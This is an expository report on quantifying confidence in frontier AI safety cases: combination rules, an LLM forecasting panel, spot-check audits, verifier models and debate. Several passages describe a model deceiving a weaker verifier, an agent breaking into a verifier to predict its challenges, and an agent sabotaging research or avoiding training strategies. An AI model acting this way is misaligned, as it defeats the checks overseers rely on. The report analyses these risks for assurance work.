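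Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, and the fragment is a small part of a full safety case. In an argument with 100 parts, doubt about each part would have to average about one in 2,000 to reach 95% overall. Both rules also penalise careful developers, since every extra condition they spell out lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby have suggested raising the numbers by hand to reward an argument made of smaller, better-justified steps, but the result then depends on how much the assessor chooses to raise them.

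The calculation may still help a developer decide what to work on. In the example, Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting a doubt about undetected attacks would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85%. By the product rule, this would increase confidence in the whole claim by about 42%, while raising confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90% would increase it by only 12.5%. Such comparisons need less precise inputs than a decision to release a model.

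### Parts that support the same claim

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top-level claim, almost regardless of how the argument works. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they instead choose a rule for each step of the argument. They consider all the ways a claim could be false, each with a probability, and ask which ones the supporting claims rule out.

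Suppose two methods support the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which could cause trouble if a fault made it run. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the methods' errors are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. The product rule, which multiplies the two confidences, would have lowered it to 85.5%.

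In other arguments, each part covers a separate share of the risk. If one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%, and the assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident about them respectively, the weighted average confidence is 90.5%.

The table shows what the rules give for the same three parts, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the parts relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
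|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three; dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| The claim needs all three; they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| The claim needs all three; each is more likely if the earlier ones are true | Multiply 90% by conditional probabilities of 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
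| The weaker parts only repeat what the strongest shows | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending on which rule combines the same three inputs. The choice of rule therefore matters at least as much as the estimates of the inputs, and it also takes judgement. The most favourable result assumes independence, which is as hard to establish for two kinds of evidence as for two safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two supporting claims, each held with 49% confidence. Multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

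The published rule also multiplies the result of each step by the assessor's confidence in the side-claim. If she is 90% confident that testing and code analysis are different enough, her 99.5% drops to about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because the rule treats the main claim as false if the two methods overlap, even though she would still have the evidence from testing. If overlap is the only worry, her confidence should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The rule is cautious, but it gives an assessor a reason to leave out good evidence.

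For the cyber fragment, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the probabilities of the three stages is exactly right, because each stage assumes that the earlier ones succeeded. This gives about 22% without the seventh part. But even here the product is only a lower bound, because the three claims guarantee the result but aren't necessary for it. The company could take two days to detect an attack and three to revise the safety case, and still meet the seven-day limit.

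### How much the evidence adds

All of these rules need a starting probability for each claim that rests directly on evidence. An assessor might be 99% confident in such a claim mainly because she believed it before seeing the evidence. To find out how much the evidence adds, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they use is

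log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the measure is zero and the evidence should not change anyone's mind.

They illustrate this with a program that has to pass a set of tests, using probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". Before the tests, the program has a 98.5% chance of being correct. A correct program passes 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time because the oracle that marks the answers is unreliable. Passing raises the probability of correctness only to 99.5%. If the program fails, there is still a 59% chance that it is correct.

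If the engineers first confirm that the specification is clear enough to test against, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, and passing raises the probability that the program is correct to 99.85%. A safety case that reports a clean test run should therefore also report how often an unsafe model would have passed.

### Fifty copies of one model as a panel of experts

Some claims, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system, need a forecast. The Delphi method is an established way to get forecasts from experts. Panel members answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, and gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

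Each copy gave a probability as a percentage. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

As a test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is a good result, particularly since the human forecasters could use later news. But calibration is only part of forecasting skill. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a panel that answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will happen.

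Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was to be upheld, and ran the whole process ten times.

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actors' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
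| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut the system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
| The developer cannot see all the ways people enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Because the standard deviations are small, another team running the same procedure would probably get similar numbers. This is an advantage over a human panel, whose members would remember their earlier answers if asked again. Other researchers can also inspect the instructions and test how changing them affects the results.

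Repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate. All 50 "experts" learned from the same data, so they may share mistakes and repeat them when asked again. The procedure also encourages agreement by showing the copies each other's answers and giving more weight to those that change least. Some of the initial disagreement comes from a randomness setting the researchers chose, although they report similar results over a range of settings.

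The Metaculus test may not apply to these questions either, because "cyber risks outpace monitoring" lacks the date and the rule for deciding the answer that a forecasting question has. Seven of the eight estimates are within 11 points of each other, so the panel may have had little basis for telling those defeaters apart.

Taken at face value, the estimates would seriously undermine the safety case. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them would be upheld would be about one in 3,700. However much they overlapped, it would be at most 27%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or reduce most of these defeaters, so the estimates apply to an unfinished argument.

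A human panel would need a similar check on questions from its own field. For example, before estimating the damage a model might cause, cybersecurity experts could forecast how many amateurs will complete a hacking exercise with the model's help, and the organisers could then run the exercise. To get from a test score to an amount of harm, even a panel that did well would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, how much the model would improve their chances and how much damage a success would do. If each of these four estimates could be three times too low, their product could be 81 times too low.

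### Implausible results and untested methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense.

In one example, a system is argued to be safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, so the argument depends on the list being complete. The method's inventors were 90% confident that the engineers had dealt with the listed hazards and 85% confident that the list was complete, and they calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list's completeness to 99.9%, the result rose to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.01%, which means near certainty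 that the list had gaps, the result fell only to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject the argument at the soundness stage if confidence in the list were that low. If someone did the calculation anyway, multiplying by confidence in the side-claim would give far more sensible results: 76.5% for the original example, 89.9% with the better list and 0.009% with the worthless one.

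In another counterexample, an assessor is 95% confident in one claim and 50% confident in another, for an average of 72.5%. If she splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average of all eleven is 90.9%, although she has learned nothing new. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and argue that ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

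A better answer is to weight each claim by its share of the risk. If the stronger claim covers half the risk, splitting it into ten pieces doesn't change their combined weight, and the result stays at 72.5%. But the assessor then has to estimate how the risk divides among the claims, and for a new kind of AI system she may have little evidence for that estimate.

These replies deal with the arithmetic, but Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint is that they found little evidence that any of the methods gives trustworthy results in practice. The inventors mostly offered a single example with a plausible answer, but a regulator needs a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. The same complaint applies to Bloomfield and Rushby's newer rules, which also rest on derivations and worked examples. Nobody has shown that systems with a calculated confidence of 95% are safe more often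 than systems with 80%.

Vague words can mislead decision-makers, and so can wrong numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. A percentage would have made the meaning clear. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers were worried about rubber seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk figures that were far too low. A safety case should therefore give the reasons for doubt next to any figure, so that readers can see what the figure leaves out.

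### Confidence from the way a system is built

Feakins and colleagues consider assessing confidence a defining feature of a safety case, but they don't think it has to produce a number. They accept qualitative arguments, and they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because the models are unpredictable and much about them is uncertain. The notation in their example lets the writer mark claims that come with a separate statement of confidence.

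They also argue that engineers trust an aircraft mainly because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and only in small part because it didn't crash in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby quantify this idea. If assessors are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure. An observer with no prior knowledge could give only even odds on another n hours.

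Regulators can also approve the first few aircraft for the first few months, then extend the approval as experience accumulates, so they don't need assurance for the fleet's whole life on its first day. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that, with both of these advantages, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough, compared with a billion hours if testing were the only evidence.

The 95% has to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Frontier developers don't understand their models that well. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that random testing and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, give very low confidence when nobody understands how the model works. They recommend adding a simple monitor that engineers can assess thoroughly. A developer who does this can at least base the prior on a component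 she understands.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even a modest doubt about the argument puts a floor under the risk that a safety case can credibly claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about scientific risk assessments, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula for a safety case:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_flawed.

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_flawed is the risk if it is not. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at one in 1,000. Then

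R = 0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer did more work within the same argument and lowered the claim to one in a trillion, the reviewer's estimate would hardly change.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk, if the claim is one in a billion |
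|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

To meet Buhl, Sett and colleagues' illustrative threshold of one in ten million per year, this reviewer would need the chance of a flaw to be no more than about one in 10,000. If the argument had only seven parts, each could carry a doubt of only about one in 70,000, because the doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues thought even one in 140 would be extremely hard to achieve, and it is difficult to imagine a panel of experts that could tell one in 70,000 from one in 7,000.

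The reviewer also has to judge how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a flaw doesn't make disaster certain. She has to ask what she would believe about the system if she had never seen the argument. Two reasonable people could easily differ by a factor of 100 on this, and their estimates of the overall risk would then differ by nearly as much. The formula is therefore much better for showing that a claim of one in a billion isn't credible than for producing a reliable estimate.

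It does suggest that a developer can make progress by restricting access or releasing a model gradually, which may reduce the harm even if the main argument is wrong. If such measures cut the risk in that case from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the overall risk in the example falls to about one in ten million, a reduction that no amount of extra precision in the original argument could achieve.

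A second argument that relies on different evidence could also help. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, which also brings the risk down to about one in ten million. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that they share a flaw, perhaps because they rely on the same judge, the overall risk can't fall below about one in a million, however different the arguments are otherwise.

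### Looking for the flaw

A reviewer can gain more by looking for flaws in the argument than by refining her estimate of the probability that it has one. Aviation provides a clue about where to look. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Daniels and Tudor, attribute modern aircraft accidents to mistakes in deciding what a system has to do and which hazards it must survive. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before the two fatal crashes. By analogy, the reviewer of an AI safety case should probably spend more time on the list of harms and the assumptions about users than on the confidence intervals.

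Barrett and colleagues suggest organising the search for flaws like a trial, in which the developer's team makes the strongest case it can and challengers try just as hard to break it. The team attacks its own argument first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite a case in which external reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. The reviewers found this partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

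Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, or at least largely correct each other. That seems optimistic if the developer writes all the documents and decides which ones the challengers see, and the challengers have only a few days to read the case.

They leave open how much confidence should rise when the developer resolves a defeater. Resolving it might only restore the reader's earlier confidence, or it might raise her confidence above that level because the argument has survived a serious challenge. The answer probably depends on what the challengers found. The reader has good reason to trust a case more if skilled challengers spend months on it and find only small problems. But if they find three serious flaws in the first week, she should expect more, even after the developer has fixed those three.

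## Audit: checking a developer's figures without repeating all the tests

Outside challengers can find gaps in an argument by reading it, but they can't check a test result that way. The developer has the model, the records of how people use it and the staff who judged its replies, and also a financial interest in a good result. An outsider could repeat all the tests, but that would take as much work as the original testing. An auditor wants to catch a false figure with far less work, even if the developer does everything it can to deceive her.

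Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied a version of this problem called PAC verification (for "probably approximately correct"). Suppose a company trains a filter and claims it makes nearly as few mistakes as the best possible filter of the same type. An auditor can measure the filter's own error rate from a modest sample, but to find out whether a much better filter exists, she might have to train one. In PAC verification, the company helps her check. If it is honest, she should end up with a filter whose error rate is at most α · opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error rate of any filter of that type. If it lies, she should accept a worse filter only with a small probability, however much computing power the company has. How much this helps depends on the type of model. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power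 of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, give a pattern-finding task on n yes-or-no inputs where the auditor needs only a fixed number of random examples, whereas without help she would need a number of queries that grows with n. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a case where checking takes about as much data as learning. These results concern mathematical functions far simpler than language models.

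### Spot-checking a claimed failure rate

A safety case more often needs a simpler fact, such as how often a model fails. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) designed audits for such claims in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail on 20% of a certain type of attack prompt, and an expert has to read each reply to decide whether it is harmful. The auditor might want to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 20%, and reject it if the true rate is more than two points away. If the true rate is between one and two points away, the audit may accept or reject the claim. The difference between the two limits is the tolerance gap g, here 0.01.

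Ignoring constants, the simplest version works like this:

1. The auditor draws 1/g² prompts at random, which is 10,000, and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them, has its experts judge the replies, and returns 10,000 labels.
3. The auditor checks that the share of replies labelled harmful is close enough to 20%.
4. She picks 1/g of the prompts at random, which is 100, runs the model on those herself and judges the replies. If any of her labels differs from the developer's, she rejects the claim.

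The developer has to submit every label before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If the safeguards failed on 22% of the 10,000 sampled replies and the developer reports 21%, at least 100 labels must be false. Each random check then has at least a 1% chance of finding a false label, so 100 checks have at least a 63% chance of finding one, and 300 checks at least 95%. If an expert charges $50 to judge a reply, 100 checks cost the auditor $5,000, while labeling all 10,000 replies costs the developer $500,000.

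The published formula has large constants, so it requires about 350,000 prompts to keep the probability of a wrong verdict below 5%, whether the claim is true or false. In the worst case only one label in 400 is false, so the auditor needs to check about 1,500 replies, which is still fewer than one in 200.

The 5% covers two risks. The sample may misrepresent the population, which is the risk a confidence level describes, or the checks may miss the false labels, which is a soundness error. The auditor can set the size of both risks in advance. An honest developer will also occasionally fail the audit. Couteau and colleagues prove that no audit can be certain to pass every true claim of this kind unless someone examines a substantial share of all possible inputs.

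The auditor can leave most of the judging to the developer, but she can't reduce the sampling. Suppose the true rate is 22%, but the developer behaves exactly as an honest developer would if it were 20%. Only the auditor's own sample can reveal the difference, and it takes thousands of random draws to tell 22% from 20%, whatever the developer reports.

The help also saves the auditor much less work when failures are rare. If the developer claims that the model never fails, she needs only about 1/g prompts, but she has to judge all the replies herself, because the developer could label every failure harmless and she would find out only by checking one of them. To rule out a failure probability above one in a million with 95% confidence, she would need about three million checks, as many as she would need without help. The method is therefore useful for common failures, such as made-up facts,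 but it does not reduce the number of checks needed for claims about rare catastrophes.

### Generated prompts and shared audits

An audit takes less work if a public program generates the prompts from random numbers, because the auditor then has to generate only the prompts she checks, about 1/g of the total.

Several auditors can also share one set of prompts. The parties first fix the model, the prompt generator and the rules for judging replies. They then take the generator's random numbers from a public event that nobody can predict or control, such as a future lottery draw. The developer evaluates the model on this set once, and each auditor spot-checks the results on prompts she secretly chooses from it. The same set can support many claims. By the published formula, 100 claims need little more than twice as many prompts as one claim, although each new rule for judging replies needs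 its own labels.

The result applies only to generated prompts. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between generated and real prompts, the real failure rate may differ from the generated one by up to τ. Claims about small groups are much less secure. If τ is 1% and teenagers write 5% of the generated prompts, the general bound allows the failure rate among real teenagers to differ from the rate among generated ones by as much as 50 percentage points. The audit provides no way to measure τ, so someone has to establish it separately.

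### When the two judges disagree

So far, we have assumed that the auditor and the developer would give the same prompt the same label. In practice, two experts may disagree about a reply, and a model that chooses its words partly at random may give the auditor a different reply from the one the developer saw. An honest developer would then fail the fourth step.

Couteau and colleagues describe the disagreement by its average size, the mean mismatch κ. If every label is either "harmful" or "harmless", κ is the share of prompts on which the two judges disagree. The usable gap then shrinks to

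g − 2κ.

The mismatch counts twice because it can narrow the gap between honest claims and claims the auditor should reject from both sides. An honest claim may be wrong by up to one percentage point, and the auditor's judge may make the error look κ larger. A claim she should reject is wrong by more than two points, but her judge may make the error look κ smaller. The table shows the effect for g = 0.01, again ignoring constants.

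| Mean mismatch | Usable gap | Prompts | Auditor's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | about 16,000 | about 160 |
| 0.4% | 0.002 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.5% | 0 | the method fails | the method fails |

Judges of harm can disagree far more than this. *SARSteer* compared a judge model with human labels and found that the two disagreed on 46 of 500 replies, or 9.2%. At that rate, the tolerance gap would have to exceed 18.4 percentage points. An auditor who accepts errors of up to one point could then be sure of catching only errors of more than about 19 points, so a developer might claim a failure rate of 20% undetected when the true rate was 39%.

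The audit also needs a different kind of check, because a single conflicting label no longer proves that the developer lied. Suppose the developer reports 2,000 harmful replies in the sample of 10,000. The auditor asks how many are in each half of the sample, then picks a half at random and asks for the same counts within it. After about 14 splits, one reply remains, and she compares the developer's label for it with her own.

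At each split, the developer has to give the counts for both halves before it learns which half the auditor will choose. If it left out 100 harmful replies, the two counts must also be 100 too low in total. The average error per reply therefore stays at 1% at every split, however the developer distributes it. The auditor repeats the process many times and rejects the claim only if the final labels conflict more often than honest disagreement would explain.

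This protocol verifies the failure rate according to the developer's judge and assumes the limit on κ. To show with 95% confidence that κ is below 0.4%, both judges would have to agree on all of about 750 randomly chosen replies, and the developer would have to report its judge's labels truthfully. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since both could miss the same kind of harm.

### What the audit takes for granted

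Apart from the judges, the guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **Fresh data.** The auditor draws the prompts after training has finished, and the developer has not seen them before. Otherwise the developer could train the model to do well on those prompts.
- **An unchanged model.** The developer does not alter the model after seeing the prompts. Cryptographic proofs that a reply came from a particular model, like those of Anthropic's FlashProve, might help to enforce this. A developer that updates its model every month needs an audit every month.
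- **The right input distribution.** The auditor can draw prompts from the population that the claim is about. For a chatbot, the developer usually holds the users' conversations, so she may have to rely on the company she is auditing for the sample itself. Before release, there are no such conversations.

The last assumption seems the hardest to meet. An auditor could ask users to donate their conversations, but people planning a crime are unlikely to volunteer. A regulator with the legal power to take a random sample from the developer's records would find the assumption much easier to meet.

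### People as verifiers

These audits also assume that the auditor can judge a reply once she has read it. If the reply is a long proof or a large program, she may need the model to explain it and may make mistakes following the explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how such mistakes affect the guarantee.

The reviewer asks the model to support a claim and checks one detail at a time. Let q be the largest probability that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and c the smallest probability that she does carry it out correctly. Even if every mistake she makes favours the model, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

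1 − c(1 − q).

The auditor rejects the claim at the first failed check. She accepts it once enough checks have passed that the product of this bound over them is at most a chosen level δ. The probability that she ever accepts a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

Her mistakes matter mainly when the claim is true. Suppose q is one half, as in the graph example, and δ is 5%. The table is for the case where the model always answers her questions adequately.

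| Checks she carries out correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

Each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the reviewer is unreliable, there may be no number of checks that keeps the risks of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones both low.

Claims with many parts are especially hard to audit. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and a bad schedule may violate only one of them. A reviewer who checks requirements at random and gets 90% of checks right needs more than 300 passed checks to reach a δ of 5%. With 10% of her checks wrong, she would have almost no guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule. A manual with one dangerous passage in 1,000 would require about ten times as many checks.

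Splitting a task into small checks helps only if each check becomes much easier. One worked example compares two ways of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), using assumed figures for human reliability. The probability that the reviewer accepts a wrong answer is at most 6.2% if she does the whole multiplication herself, and at most 3.3% if she spends the same total effort on five quick random tests.

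Whoever applies the theorem must supply the value of c. That value has to hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers worded to confuse the reviewer, so an average success rate among volunteers does not establish it. The researchers have not tried the method on people, and the earlier experiments they cite are not very encouraging. When Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument, the judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable. Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

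### Language models as verifiers

A language model could do the checking instead. In *Trust but Verify*, one model gives an answer with three to five supporting claims, and a second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The researchers treat an answer as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it.

This worked well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the questions, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini checked the answers. The checker accepted only 43% of them, but 97.6% of those were right, compared with 62.8% of the rest.

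The researchers then tried 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that covers many academic subjects. The last two columns come from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which analyses the same runs.

| Model answering | Verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
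| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% | not available | not available |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 36.9% | 73.5% |

For the weakest pair, acceptance was no better than chance at indicating that an answer was right. It may even have indicated that an answer was more likely to be wrong, although the 7.1-point difference is just small enough to be sampling error. The researchers suspect that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. The middle pair's 4.3-point difference is also doubtful, because the later analysis found no record of whether the first model had changed its answers.

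The strongest pair did much better, with a difference of 27.9 points. Its verifier still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, far too many for a safety case. Newer models would probably do better on these questions, but a developer would most want a verifier's help with questions that are too hard for people to check, and those may be too hard for the verifier as well.

The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told it was arguing with a smaller model. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers, or 14.9%. These unintended mistakes were probably harder to catch because they occurred on the hardest questions, where Haiku was also likely to be wrong. None of these averages is a soundness error, since a model trained to deceive Haiku might succeed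 much more often.

### Verifiers with a proven bound

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models as provers against conventional programs in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. In 40 of the 100 tasks in their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, the model must answer a series of random challenges, and the soundness error is below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

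One of the six types of interactive task is the earlier problem of proving that two graphs are different. It uses 24 independent challenges, so the error is 2⁻²⁴. In three other types, the verifier turns the claim into equations between polynomials and tests them at points chosen at random from about two quintillion numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree are equal at only a few points, so a false claim almost certainly fails, with an error below 2⁻⁴⁹.

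With ten minutes for each of the 40 tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol completed 24, Claude 5 Opus 18 and Kimi K3 only 3. All the statements were true, so each failure meant that a model had not proved a true statement. Many runs went wrong because of practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or the tools, and GPT-5.6-Terra made such errors in 45% of its runs. When an expert explained how each problem was built and suggested a strategy, GPT-5.6-Terra solved 22 problems, up from 9.

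Weak models did badly both here and on Humanity's Last Exam, but the consequences were very different because a weak prover leaves true statements unproved, while a weak verifier accepts false ones. In Merlin-Bench, the verifier checks an exact mathematical statement, so the bound on the chance of cheating successfully holds however persuasive the model is. Shu and colleagues derive this bound mathematically. Confirming it by experiment would take about 25 million attempts to cheat, all unsuccessful.

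The bound still assumes that the program follows the protocol correctly and that the model can't see the verifier's random numbers. An agent that broke into the verifier's computer could predict the challenges and prepare its answers. A developer using such a verifier would need to protect it from the model, and a proof about the containment software could support that part of the safety case.

### Training a model through debate

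No program of this kind can check whether an AI system is doing honest research. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, consider an AI agent that works inside an AI company and could sabotage its research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, which gives each of the two AI debaters a reason to expose the other's errors. The safety case depends on four claims:

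- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate gives mostly honest answers.
- The agent stays mostly honest while the company uses it, because training continues.
- The company uses the agent only for work that can tolerate some errors.

If the first three claims hold, dishonest answers are rare on average over the agent's tasks. The argument gives no guarantee for any single task, so it needs the fourth claim. The company could tolerate occasional dishonest answers if serious harm would require many false results, but not if one false result were enough to get a dangerous model approved.

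The first claim assumes that training explores enough strategies to find the best ones. A model that deliberately avoided certain strategies could prevent this, because training can't reward behaviour that never occurs. The second claim assumes that honesty is the best strategy in a debate. But a dishonest debater might make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw in the time available. The claim also assumes that human judges make few systematic mistakes, since the debaters would learn to exploit any they made. Formal proofs about debate do not establish that judges are this reliable, because they treat human judgements as correct by definition, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains.

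In experiments, human and AI judges were more accurate after hearing two debaters than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This is evidence that debate helps judges, but the second claim, about how a model will behave after training, is much stronger. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues present the missing steps as open research problems. For now, a reviewer could give the argument only a credence, with little evidence to base it on.

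## Documents: what developers and regulators state, and whether it can be checked

How much credence an argument deserves depends partly on whether anyone outside the company can test its claims. A checkable claim is a safety claim precise enough that another party could test it and find it false. To pass six tests, it needs:

1. a defined failure, so that two people who look at the same incident will usually agree on whether it counts;
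2. a stated population of inputs, with dates, because a model can fail at different rates with different users;
3. a measurement fixed in advance, including the sample size, the judge and the rule for stopping;
4. a bound with its confidence level;
5. a list of assumptions, which tells critics where to look for defeaters;
6. access for someone who is able to refute the claim and doesn't gain from confirming it.

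Without the access condition, a developer could meet all the others with an invented figure. Worst-case guarantees meet the conditions more easily than failure rates do, because they involve no input distribution or sampling error.

### A vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer states that its model does not meaningfully help amateurs carry out cyberattacks. No test result could disprove this, because the developer can always reply that the help wasn't meaningful. The table shows a version of the claim that can be checked.

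| Test | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Defined failure | A reply contains code that breaks into at least one of 200 listed test computers. |
| Population of inputs | Messages from consumer accounts during March, except those of approved security professionals |
| Measurement fixed in advance | On 1 March the developer registers a plan to draw 47,400 replies at random in April and run all the code in them. |
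| Bound and confidence level | If at most one reply fails, the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. |
| Assumptions | The model and its filters do not change during March, and the test computers resemble those that amateurs attack. |
| Access | AISI may draw its own sample from the same records and repeat the test. |

If AISI also draws 47,400 replies and ten or more fail, it has good grounds to reject the claim, because a model with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail that often only about 2% of the time. With two to nine failures, the sample would neither support nor refute the claim.

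The new claim covers much less than the old one, leaving out phishing emails, advice in plain English, business accounts, and attacks assembled from several replies. The developer still has to argue that a rate this low keeps the actual harm acceptable. But critics can now see what is missing and argue about that instead of what "meaningfully" means.

### What the EU Code and two state laws require

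The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, requires developers who sign it to estimate the "probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, meaning each large-scale risk that comes from such a model. They may give the estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of a range of percentages.

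Signatories also have to define measurable risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers they will accept. They must add a safety margin that allows for weak tests, for safeguards that people get around, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Requiring them to consider past accuracy is a good idea. OpenAI, for example, could base its margin on the errors in its forecasts for GPT-5.4. But the Code does not set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk, so each developer chooses both.

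Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Officials can therefore examine claims that the public can't, if they have the staff.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far third parties took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single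 incident. Anthropic (2026) recommends a matching definition in its legislative proposals. The figures for deaths and damage are precise enough to define a failure, but one lawyer could read "material" as a probability of 1% and another as one in a million.

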